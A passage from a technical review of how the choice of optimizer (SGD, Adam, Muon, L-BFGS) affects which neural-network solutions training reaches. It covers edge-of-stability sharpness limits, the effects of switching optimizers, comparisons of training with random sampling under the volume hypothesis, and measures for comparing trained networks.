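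Networks partway along the AdamW-to-Muon path also did better than expected on text from other datasets in nearly all the cases Zhang and colleagues tried. Such gains may not require combining two optimizers. Kiss and colleagues matched the neurons of pairs of very wide ResNet-20 networks that differed in their random seeds, then interpolated between them. Moving 10% of the way from one network towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving in a random direction did not raise it.

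Zhang and colleagues trained the GPT-2 networks independently, so the experiment doesn't test whether AdamW and Muon runs from the same starting weights end in the same basin. Networks trained with the same optimizer ended in different basins, with loss barriers on the straight lines between them, but they had similar singular values. The shape of the singular value distribution depended on the optimizer.

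## Curvature measurements and changes of optimizer during training

Curvature measurements can show whether an optimizer could have stayed at a given solution. The gradient is zero at every zero-loss solution, so a run placed exactly on one would never move. Real runs are always slightly off, and at some solutions each step moves them farther away. For gradient descent, the learning rate and batch size determine where this happens.

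### The steepest valley gradient descent can settle in

Close to a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a parabola. Suppose there is one weight x, and the loss is ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent is

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires S to be below 2/η. If S is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

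With a learning rate η of 0.1, gradient descent on a parabola converges only if the curvature is below 2/η = 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.9, so a run that starts 0.001 away is about 0.00000003 away after 100 steps. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the same run ends up 13.8 away. A loss with many weights has a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the steepest one sets the limit, so gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) is at most 2/η.

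The model that predicts pqx shows how this selects a solution. With a single training example (input 1, target 1) and the loss ½(pq − 1)², the sharpness at any zero-loss solution is p² + q², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). Gradient descent started at (4, 0.25025) with a learning rate of 0.1 stays near (4, 0.25). With a learning rate of 0.2, the sharpness limit falls to 10, and the weights oscillate more and more widely for about a dozen steps before settling near (1, 1). The starting weights determine the endpoint at the lower rate but have almost no influence on it at the higher one.

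### Training at the edge of stability

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) report that sharpness in real networks tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Theory has not explained this rise. When they trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with full batches and a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then oscillated and the loss rose, but the run did not diverge. The sharpness dropped back below 200 and the oscillations shrank. This cycle repeated for the rest of training. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

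Training survives because the curvature differs from place to place. Suppose the weights swing by a distance x along the steepest direction u, around a midpoint. The gradient is then roughly

∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇L is the gradient at the midpoint and ∇S points towards higher sharpness. The middle term changes sign with every swing and averages out. The last term never changes sign, so the average step moves the weights towards lower sharpness, and wider swings push harder.

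Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow, which closely predicted the loss curves of real runs. In the central flow, the learning rate η of gradient descent sets the speed of training and also keeps the run out of regions with sharpness above 2/η.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, measured how closely runs approach the limit. They trained small networks with gradient descent on 1,000 images, using the squared loss and five random initializations for each learning rate. The table gives the average sharpness of the solutions:

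| Learning rate | Limit (2/η) | Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | Airplanes and cars (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Diverged |

The standard deviation of the sharpness across initializations was 0.6 or less, except in the first clothing entry, where it was 4.3. Sharpness therefore barely depended on the random initialization, but it changed by a factor of more than 100 with the learning rate. The stability limit would also have allowed much flatter solutions at low learning rates, so it explains only why the runs did not end at sharper ones.

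### How small batches tighten the limit

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of noise with a model that has one weight, x, and two training points. The model fits both points at x = 0 and at x = 1, and the average loss has a curvature of 2 at both solutions. At x = 0, each point's own loss also has a curvature of 2. At x = 1, one point's loss has a curvature of 0.2 and the other's has 3.8.

With a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent multiplies its displacement from either solution, x = 0 or x = 1, by −0.4 at each step, so both are stable. Near x = 1, SGD with one example per step multiplies the displacement by 0.86 when it draws the first point and by −1.66 when it draws the second. One step of each makes the distance 1.43 times larger, so SGD moves away from x = 1 and ends at x = 0.

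Wu and colleagues call the spread of curvature between examples the non-uniformity. For SGD with a batch size B much smaller than the dataset, a solution has to meet two approximate conditions:

sharpness ≤ 2/η and non-uniformity ≤ √B/η

The second condition doesn't involve sharpness, but the quantity it constrains rose and fell with sharpness in the trained networks, so SGD's solutions were also flatter. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) shows that the effect of noise is limited. SGD has the same stability limit as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise. Smaller batches can only lower this limit, but at moderate batch sizes it is already very close to gradient descent's.

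### Adam's limit applies to rescaled curvature

Momentum raises the limit. If an optimizer steps along a running average of gradients, as Adam does, its path on the parabola follows

next x = (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)S) × current x − β₁ × previous x

At the edge of stability, the weight flips between x and −x forever. Putting that pattern into the formula gives a limit of

(2 + 2β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ of 0.9. Adam also divides each weight's step by √v, so the limit applies to the curvature after the same division. For a single weight, this rescaled curvature is S/√v. For a network, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the rescaling.

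In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this formula, which strictly holds only if v stays fixed. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with full batches and varied the learning rate and both of Adam's averaging settings. The rescaled sharpness rose to the predicted value and stayed there. With seven other adaptive optimizers, including AdamW and RMSProp, it also settled around each optimizer's own limit. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) with small batches, the rescaled sharpness stayed below the limit and was lower for smaller batches.

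Adam can become stable again without moving to a flatter region. With a learning rate of 0.001, its stability limit is a rescaled curvature (curvature divided by √v) of 38,000. A weight with a curvature of 500 and a √v of 0.01 has a rescaled curvature of 50,000, so it starts to oscillate. The oscillations produce large gradients, which raise √v. Once √v reaches 0.02, the rescaled curvature is 25,000 and the weight is stable, though its curvature is still 500.

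Cohen and colleagues saw this cycle at low learning rates, where the ordinary sharpness kept rising after the rescaled sharpness had levelled off. At a higher learning rate, Adam moved to flatter regions, as gradient descent does. They also found that, on two image networks, Adam reached much sharper solutions than momentum gradient descent when both trained for the same number of steps. But momentum with a low learning rate reached sharper solutions than Adam with a high one, so neither optimizer always finds the sharper solution.

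The later work on central flows analyses a version of RMSProp that divides every weight's step by the same number. Its step size adjusts itself to about 2/S, the largest that is stable at the current weights. The learning rate then controls only how strongly the oscillations push towards lower sharpness. Ordinary RMSProp also has this kind of push. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed it from their equations, the path went through sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. RMSProp therefore has no fixed limit on sharpness but still tends towards flatter regions. The analysis covers full-batch training and omits Adam's momentum.

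### Other geometries, including Muon's

*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) extends sharpness to any norm. It defines generalized sharpness as the largest curvature along any step of length one, measured in the optimizer's own norm. For the loss ½(x₁ + x₂)², this is 2 under the Euclidean norm and 4 under the largest-entry norm, where the step (1, 1) has length one. In full-batch runs with several norms, the generalized sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it. For descent under the largest-entry norm on CIFAR-10, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η.

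For some non-Euclidean norms, the starting point can also determine whether a run converges. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that only norms derived from an inner product, such as the Euclidean norm, have a sharp step-size threshold for convergence on every bowl-shaped quadratic loss. In their two-weight example with another norm, every run converges at step sizes below 4/3. Between 4/3 and 2, about a third of the starting directions they plotted lead to the minimum and the others diverge.

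Muon doesn't fit Adam's formula. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived the rescaling implied by Muon's steps and measured the curvature after applying it. In a small network trained with full batches on 1,600 CIFAR-10 images, the rescaled curvature exceeded the predicted limit, but training did not diverge. The ordinary sharpness rose until the network had fitted the data and then fell rapidly, whereas under Adam and RMSProp it levelled off. They suspect that Muon's steps line up poorly with the steepest directions, but they did not test this, and Muon's exact limit remains unknown.

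### Continuing with a different optimizer

These limits suggest a test. Researchers train a network with one optimizer until it fits the data, continue from the same weights with another, and see whether the solution holds. Wu and colleagues did this with networks that gradient descent had trained at a learning rate of 0.1. One training set contained 1,000 clothing images and the other had 200 extra images with random labels. On the second set, the solution had a sharpness of 19.9, a non-uniformity of 51.7 and a test accuracy of 71.4%. They continued from it in four ways:

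| Continued with | Sharpness limit | Non-uniformity limit | Result | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, rate 0.1, batch 100 | 20 | About 100 | Stayed | 70.9% |
| SGD, rate 0.1, batch 4 | 20 | About 20 | Left | 72.4% |
| Gradient descent, rate 0.3 | 6.7 | None | Left | 72.7% |
| Gradient descent, rate 0.5 | 4 | None | Left | 72.5% |

The limits predicted all four results. The runs that left their original solution did so within a few steps, then took much longer to fit the data again at a flatter one. Accuracy rose by about one point on this dataset and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on the clean one. These gains come from single runs, so the smaller ones may be noise.

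Gradient descent left a solution it had reached when only its learning rate changed. So when training leaves a solution after a switch of optimizer, this shows that the new update rule was responsible only if the two optimizers' settings are comparable.

The test also cannot show why the first optimizer reached its solution, because it starts from that solution. At the same learning rate, any solution that meets both of SGD's conditions also meets the one for gradient descent, so gradient descent could have stayed at the flatter solutions that SGD found. It must have ended somewhere sharper because of the path it took from the starting weights. Wu and colleagues also did not measure a loss barrier, so a departure doesn't show that the new solution lies in a different linearly connected basin.

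They ran the same test on L-BFGS, which divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature. If that estimate is accurate, the rescaled curvature is about 1 everywhere, so almost any minimum is stable for learning rates up to 2. The best solution they found with L-BFGS had a test accuracy of 69.5%. Starting from that solution, gradient descent moved to a flatter one with 70.8% and SGD to one with 73.3%.

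### Switching from Adam or Muon

Other researchers have switched optimizers during training to get better results, not to test stability. *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD* (2017) examines training that begins with Adam, for fast early progress, and finishes with SGD, for better accuracy on new data. The method estimates SGD's learning rate from the size of Adam's recent steps along the gradient. Im and colleagues also switched optimizers partway through some runs.

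The reason to switch away from Muon is different. Like sign descent, Muon takes steps of the same size however small the gradient becomes. With a fixed step of 0.01, a weight that is 0.004 from its target overshoots by 0.006 and then steps back, whatever the curvature. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, prove a version of this for a matrix-recovery problem, where Muon moves towards the solution at a steady speed but overshoots when it gets close. In their small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays at a constant learning rate, Muon reduced the loss quickly for about 500 steps and then stalled at a relatively high loss. Their experiments suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW keeps the fast start and improves the final stage. Because Muon overshoots when its steps are too long, a smaller learning rate can also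 solve the problem.

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tests whether a language model pre-trained with one optimizer does worse if it is fine-tuned with another. The experiments blended AdamW and Muon updates in varying proportions at both stages. Each stage's optimizer affected final performance separately, with little evidence of a penalty when they differed. Keeping the same optimizer could reduce forgetting of the pre-training data, but this did not improve the final results. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, a larger share of Muon during fine-tuning generally helped, regardless of the pre-training optimizer. Fine-tuning also changes the data and therefore the loss, so the experiments do not show whether a solution found by AdamW is stable under Muon.

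### Are some optimizers' solutions flatter?

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* claims that SGD finds flat solutions and L-BFGS finds sharp ones, based on four small networks trained on handwritten digits. The study started each optimizer from 75 random initializations, kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss, and searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions. The highest loss on the path was usually lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions, except in the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The L-BFGS weights were also more spread out.

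However, the study did not measure the Hessian, so "flat" and "sharp" are inferences from the paths and the spread of the weights. L-BFGS also reached a much lower training loss, and solutions at different losses are hard to compare. The direct evidence that L-BFGS finds sharper solutions comes from the switching test by Wu and colleagues.

Stupariu and Manolache (2026), in *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, did measure the Hessian. They compared Adam and Muon on ModelNet40, where the task is to recognize objects from points on their surface. One of the networks, EGNN, is equivariant, meaning that rotating the object rotates its internal features in the same way. The other two have weaker built-in geometry. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer and trained four seeds:

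| Network | Sharpness, Adam | Sharpness, Muon | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 27 | 129 | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| PointNet | 33 | 714 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| DGCNN | 12 | 136 | 87.1% | 89.1% |

Muon's solutions were 5 to 22 times sharper and also more accurate, which contradicts the common idea that flatter solutions generalize better. Two-dimensional slices of the loss nevertheless looked smoother around Muon's solutions. The sharpness figures come from one network per optimizer, the one whose accuracy was closest to the four-seed average, so they don't show how much sharpness varies between seeds.

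### The objection from rescaling

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to match can change a network's sharpness without changing its function. In the model that predicts pqx, for example, the sharpness is 2 at p = q = 1 and about 100 at p = 10 and q = 0.1. The higher sharpness of Muon's solutions on ModelNet40 could therefore come partly from the sizes of their weights, as Stupariu and Manolache acknowledge.

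The stability limits still hold despite this objection. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), because its steps depend on how the weights are scaled. Because of the objection, however, we can't conclude from a difference in sharpness that two networks compute different functions, or that one will do better on new data.

Adam's rescaled curvature still depends on how weights are scaled between layers. Making a weight ten times larger and the next layer's weight ten times smaller reduces the first weight's curvature by a factor of 100 and its typical gradient by a factor of 10. Its rescaled curvature, the ratio of the two, therefore falls by a factor of 10.

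A better answer is adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Raising both weights by 1% raises pq by 2.01% at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so the two solutions score the same. Čović and colleagues used this measure on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, after a search of 128 to 512 trials for the best settings of each optimizer:

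| Optimizer | Adaptive sharpness, constant learning rate | Adaptive sharpness, decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Muon's solutions were the flattest with a constant learning rate and the sharpest with a decaying one, so the optimizers' sharpness ranking depends on the whole training recipe, including the learning rate schedule.

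With a constant learning rate, sharper networks had a larger gap between training and validation accuracy. Within each optimizer, the gap's correlation with adaptive sharpness was between 0.45 and 0.69, while its correlation with ordinary sharpness was as low as 0.27. But networks trained with Muon had much lower adaptive sharpness without a correspondingly smaller gap, and with a decaying learning rate the correlation disappeared. Čović and colleagues conclude that adaptive sharpness removes much of the effect of scale but still depends on how the weights represent the function. Comparing the networks' predictions avoids this dependence.

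## Comparisons of training with random sampling of weights

Researchers can test how much the optimizer matters by removing it. In a procedure called guess and check, they draw all the weights at random, keep them if the network labels every training example correctly, and otherwise draw again. This procedure has no gradient, learning rate or update geometry, so the accuracy of the networks it finds on new data depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the training examples. If these networks do as well as those trained with SGD and Adam, the choice between the two optimizers can have only a secondary effect.

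A linear classifier with two weights illustrates this comparison. As before, the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label +1. Randomly drawn weights fit this example if w₁ + 2w₂ is positive, which is true for half of all directions. The weights approach the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under sign descent. Both optimizers give the new input (3, 1) the label +1, as do 75% of the random draws that fit the training example. The choice of optimizer affects the label of the new input (3, −2), which is always −1 with gradient descent and always +1 with sign descent. Of the random draws that fit, 46% give this input +1 and 54% give −1.

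### Why guess and check needs tiny datasets

If a random network labelled two-class examples by coin flips, it would fit n of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. Peleg and Hein (2024) use this probability as a baseline in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. The probability is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. A computer that tested a billion networks per second would need about four seconds to find a fit for 32 images, but about 585 years for 64.

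Random sampling can take fewer draws than the baseline, in which each added example doubles the number needed. A random network that fits n examples will also fit the next one with a probability equal to its accuracy on new data, so at 83% accuracy one more example requires only about 1.2 times as many draws. This helps explain how Peleg and Hein could extend one experiment, on handwritten 0s and 7s, to 128 images, though they kept most of their experiments to 32 or fewer. The number of draws grows faster with harder images and with more classes, since a random guess among ten classes is right only one time in ten.

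### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis, the claim that trained networks generalize well mainly because such networks fill more of weight space. The strong form claims that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, which is the initial distribution reweighted by how well each setting explains the data:

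probability density of ending at w ∝ ρ(w) × e^(−L(w))

Here ρ is the density of the random starting weights and L is the training loss, interpreted as a negative log-likelihood. Under this form, more runs can end in one region of weight space than in another with the same loss only if the first region has more probability under the initial distribution.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks, because the endpoints of gradient descent are not distributed as the formula requires, even near a single minimum. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 in one direction and 1 in another. With tiny steps, gradient descent multiplies the spread across runs by e^(−4t) in the first direction and e^(−t) in the second. If the two spreads start equal, the second is about 400 times the first at t = 2. Under the Bayesian posterior, it would be only about twice as large if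 the initial distribution is broad.

The between-basins form allows for this, because it claims only that the chance of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the share of the initial distribution that lies in the surrounding neighbourhood. The neighbourhood has to be defined by the loss. If it were defined as the basin of attraction, the claim would be true by definition, since a run ends in a region exactly when it starts in that region's basin of attraction.

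Scherlis and Belrose tested a related prediction by measuring how far they could move a trained network's weights in random directions before its outputs changed noticeably. They deliberately trained one image classifier to do badly on held-out images while fitting its training data. The volume around its weights was smaller than around those of a normally trained classifier, as the volume hypothesis predicts. This result links larger volume to better generalization in one case, but doesn't show that volume determines where training ends.

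They also offer a conjecture, which they did not test, about why adaptive optimizers sometimes generalize worse than SGD. An architecture can represent a simple function with many more weight settings than a complicated one. Natural gradient descent removes the advantage this gives simple functions, because its steps are even in function space rather than in weight space. If Adam and AdaGrad partly approximate natural gradient descent, they would partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions.

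A model with one weight θ that computes f = θ³ illustrates the comparison. If θ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, half of the draws give an f between −0.125 and 0.125, which is an eighth of the possible range. Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate as f rises. Gradient descent then changes f 16 times more slowly at θ = 0.5 than at θ = 1, so f tends to stay near zero for longer. Adam takes even steps in θ, so the ratio is 4, and natural gradient descent changes f at the same rate at both points.

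On the three-cluster problem, gradient descent learned a straight boundary and Adam learned a more complicated bent one, which is consistent with the conjecture. But the bent boundary was more accurate, so losing the preference for simple functions does not always hurt accuracy.

### Random sampling matches SGD on small tasks

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) gave an early reason to suspect that the optimizer plays a minor role. Huang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. Performance varied by method, but every trained network generalized far better than a linear model. They concluded that the shape of the loss accounts for much of this advantage.

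*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) then proposed the volume hypothesis under that name and tested it with guess and check. The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on pairs of classes from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The training sets had 2 to 32 images, and every weight was a uniform random number between −1 and 1. With over 10,000 weights, LeNet could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. The randomly drawn networks were nevertheless about as accurate on new images as those trained with SGD.

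This match depends on the method of comparison. Because enlarging the weights can lower the loss without changing any predicted label, Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing the loss, and compared only networks with similar rescaled losses. According to slides for a talk on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without this grouping, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses. But if SGD reliably reaches lower losses, and networks with lower losses generalize better, grouping by loss removes part of the optimizer's effect.

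Chiang and colleagues also tried pattern search, which changes one weight at a time and uses no gradients. It works with larger training sets, and the networks it found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. This result supports their claim that good generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer, but it is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis because pattern search is itself an optimizer.

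### Comparing the probabilities of individual functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often training and random sampling find each function, rather than only average accuracy. They defined a function as the binary labels a network gives to 100 test images, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions.

In their main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 10,000 digit images, a million times from different random weights. They stopped each SGD run when the network first labelled all the training images correctly. Drawing random weights until a network fits all 10,000 images is impossible, so they estimated the sampling probabilities with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which they could calculate and condition on the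 training labels.

The probabilities under SGD and random sampling agreed closely. For the most common functions, they usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for sampling.

Mingard and colleagues saw similar agreement with Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adadelta (another adaptive method). They also found smaller differences between optimizers. Adam and AdaGrad gave very similar probabilities, as did RMSProp and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Batch size could change the result as much as the optimizer did, since Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSProp with a batch size of 128.

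These "second-order" differences can matter in practice. Under Adam with the logistic loss, the average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced it to 2.14%. Random sampling predicts which small set of functions training is likely to find, but changing the batch size alone can more than double the error within that set.

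The adaptive optimizers showed no clear sign of the weakness that Scherlis and Belrose conjecture. AdaGrad had an average error of 1.53% with the squared loss, slightly below SGD's 1.88%. That comparison favours AdaGrad, though, because its runs continued for 64 epochs after fitting the data and SGD's did not.

The agreement also weakened when 20% of the training labels were randomized, with an average error of 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for sampling. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the sampling probability but only 24.3% of the training probability. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the sizes of basins of attraction match volumes only when the volumes differ by enormous factors. Random labels make those differences smaller, so the optimizer's path has more influence.

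### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison by Chiang and colleagues and found a flaw in the SGD runs. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the network's outputs are very large, so once it labels the training images correctly, the logistic loss and its gradient are almost zero and SGD practically stops.

With each method, they trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of 0s and 7s. With the original initialization, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, because multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number doesn't change the labels a ReLU network predicts. SGD's advantage over random sampling therefore depended on the initialization scale, much as the accuracy of SGD with a low learning rate did in the experiment by Das and colleagues.

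Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. So the solutions that SGD reaches take up only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data, at least for this task.

They then varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening a LeNet, a fully connected network or a small residual network improved accuracy under SGD but generally not under guess and check. The chance that a random network fitted the training data also stayed about the same. They conclude that the benefit of width came from SGD's bias towards solutions with larger margins. Adding layers reduced accuracy under guess and check, and usually reduced it or left it unchanged under SGD, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture.

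Peleg and Hein's narrowest network could generalize well when they trained it on 400 images. Good weights for the original task therefore existed, but SGD didn't find them from a few images. They trained all their networks with SGD, so their results show an effect of gradient training but not whether another optimizer, such as Adam or Muon, would have found those weights.

### A proof for matrix factorization

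Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, analysed matrix factorization, the kind of model in Singh's recovery task, with two or more factors. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the factors get wider and better as the number of factors grows. Experiments on 5-by-5 tables agreed with both results.

A 2-by-2 table shows why width hurts random sampling. Suppose every true entry is 1 and the model sees three of them. If the model is a product of two factors of width one, its table has rank 1, so fitting the three known entries forces the fourth to be 1. In a very wide random product, each entry is a sum of many random terms. After scaling, the entries behave like independent Gaussian draws, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth. If the draws have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared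 error on the fourth entry is 2, twice the error from guessing zero.

Multiplying many random matrices has the opposite effect. The largest singular value of the product outgrows the others, leaving the product close to rank 1. This helps guess and check when the true table has low rank. Gradient descent can favour low-rank tables even with wide factors if the starting weights are small, as in Singh's experiments. In this setting, guess and check can fail where training succeeds, depending on the shape of the model.

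### Larger training sets

The experiments by Chiang and colleagues and by Peleg and Hein used very few images, so their results might not hold for larger datasets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues that used much more data and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. For many of the models in that study, the most common test accuracy among low-loss networks was similar to or better than that of networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. Pakman and colleagues tested whether training set size could explain why these results conflict with Peleg and Hein's.

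The experiments used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so "volume" means the number of weight settings. The smallest network had about 76,000 weights, and the training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes of digits or clothing. Finding solutions by drawing weights at random was infeasible. At the accuracies reported for typical random solutions, it would take more than 10⁶⁰ draws to find a network that fits 300 digit images.

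They used the Wang–Landau algorithm instead, which walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability

min(1, g(current) / g(proposed))

and after each step it raises g for the combination where it now is. The walk therefore avoids combinations that it has visited often. When it visits all combinations about equally, g shows their relative numbers. The most common test accuracy among networks with perfect training accuracy is then the result that random sampling would almost always give. The longest of these calculations ran for almost four weeks.

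The table gives the advantage of full-batch gradient training over random sampling, in percentage points of test accuracy:

| Images | Network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Digits | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Digits | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Clothing | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Clothing | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
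| Clothing | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The advantage shrank as the training set grew, except for the deeper network on digits, where it did not shrink between 300 and 600 images. The advantage was at least five points in every case. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

How much the advantage shrank also depends on the measure. With 30 training images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training for the base network on digits, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The trend in percentage points therefore does not show that sampling will eventually match training. Binary networks trained on 600 images also differ greatly from ordinary networks trained on millions.

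The three studies that varied the size of the network also disagree about how it affects random sampling:

| Study | Effect of width on random sampling | Effect of depth on random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Little or none | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |

The studies used different tasks, networks and weight distributions, so their results don't contradict each other. But the differences between them mean that "the architecture's bias" is not fixed, and a measurement from a small network can't be assumed to apply to a large one.

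### Differences that sampling cannot detect

Even if training matched random sampling perfectly, two optimizers could still reach different solutions from the same starting weights. Suppose SGD and Adam each find function A in 60% of runs and function B in 40%, exactly as random sampling does. If their choices from a given start are unrelated, they will find different functions from 48% of starts. Sampling studies compare distributions over many starting points, so finding out whether initialization determines the solution requires comparing individual runs, as a crossed design does.

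The comparisons are also too coarse to rule out meaningful differences between optimizers. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 test images, even if they disagree on thousands of others. Pakman and colleagues used Adam for all their gradient training, including the runs they label SGD, so their results can't show how Adam differs from plain SGD. They do show that training settings can have a large effect. For the base network on 600 digit images, full-batch training reached 88.5% accuracy and mini-batch training 81.7%. This 6.8-point difference is about as large as the 6.7-point gap between mini-batch training and random sampling, though the mini-batch accuracy varied by about four points between runs.

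Direct sampling is infeasible for language models. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like those of Pythia 31M, a trained language model with 31 million parameters. This low probability doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, since all trained networks of that size would be extremely rare. Testing the hypothesis at this scale would require comparing the volumes around networks that different optimizers find, and Scherlis and Belrose's estimates don't include that comparison.

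## Comparisons of what the trained networks predict and represent

The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. The model that predicts pqx computes the same function at the distant weights (p, q) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but at (10, 0), only 0.1 away from (10, 0.1), it always predicts zero. To find out whether two optimizers lead to different behaviour, researchers compare the networks' outputs and internal activations.

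### Four measures

For classifiers, disagreement is the share of inputs to which two networks give different labels. For networks that predict a number, *Same Error, Different Function* uses the typical distance between the predictions f and g on the same N new inputs:

D(f, g) = √(average of (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² over the N inputs)

This distance can be large even when two networks have the same error. Suppose the true values are 1 and −1. A network that predicts 0.5 and −1 has the same squared error as one that predicts 1 and −0.5, but D is 0.5.

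Worst-group accuracy can reveal that a network relies on a bad rule even when its average accuracy is high. Suppose 95 of 100 bird photographs show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, and the other five show a mismatch. A network that classifies by background alone is 95% accurate on average but gets every mismatched photograph wrong. Researchers therefore split the test images into groups by label and background and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

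A network's representation of an input is the list of activations in one of its layers. With one row per input, these activations form a matrix X. Neurons in one network need not correspond to neurons in another, so researchers often compare XXᵀ, a table of how similar the representations of each pair of inputs are. Rotating the activations leaves this table unchanged. Centred kernel alignment, a common similarity score, subtracts each neuron's average activation and then measures how well the two networks' tables match, from 0 to 1.

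Effective rank, which Singh used for learned tables, also applies to representations. One common definition is e raised to the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2. Definitions vary, so effective ranks are comparable within a study but not between studies.

### Adam, SGD and misleading cues

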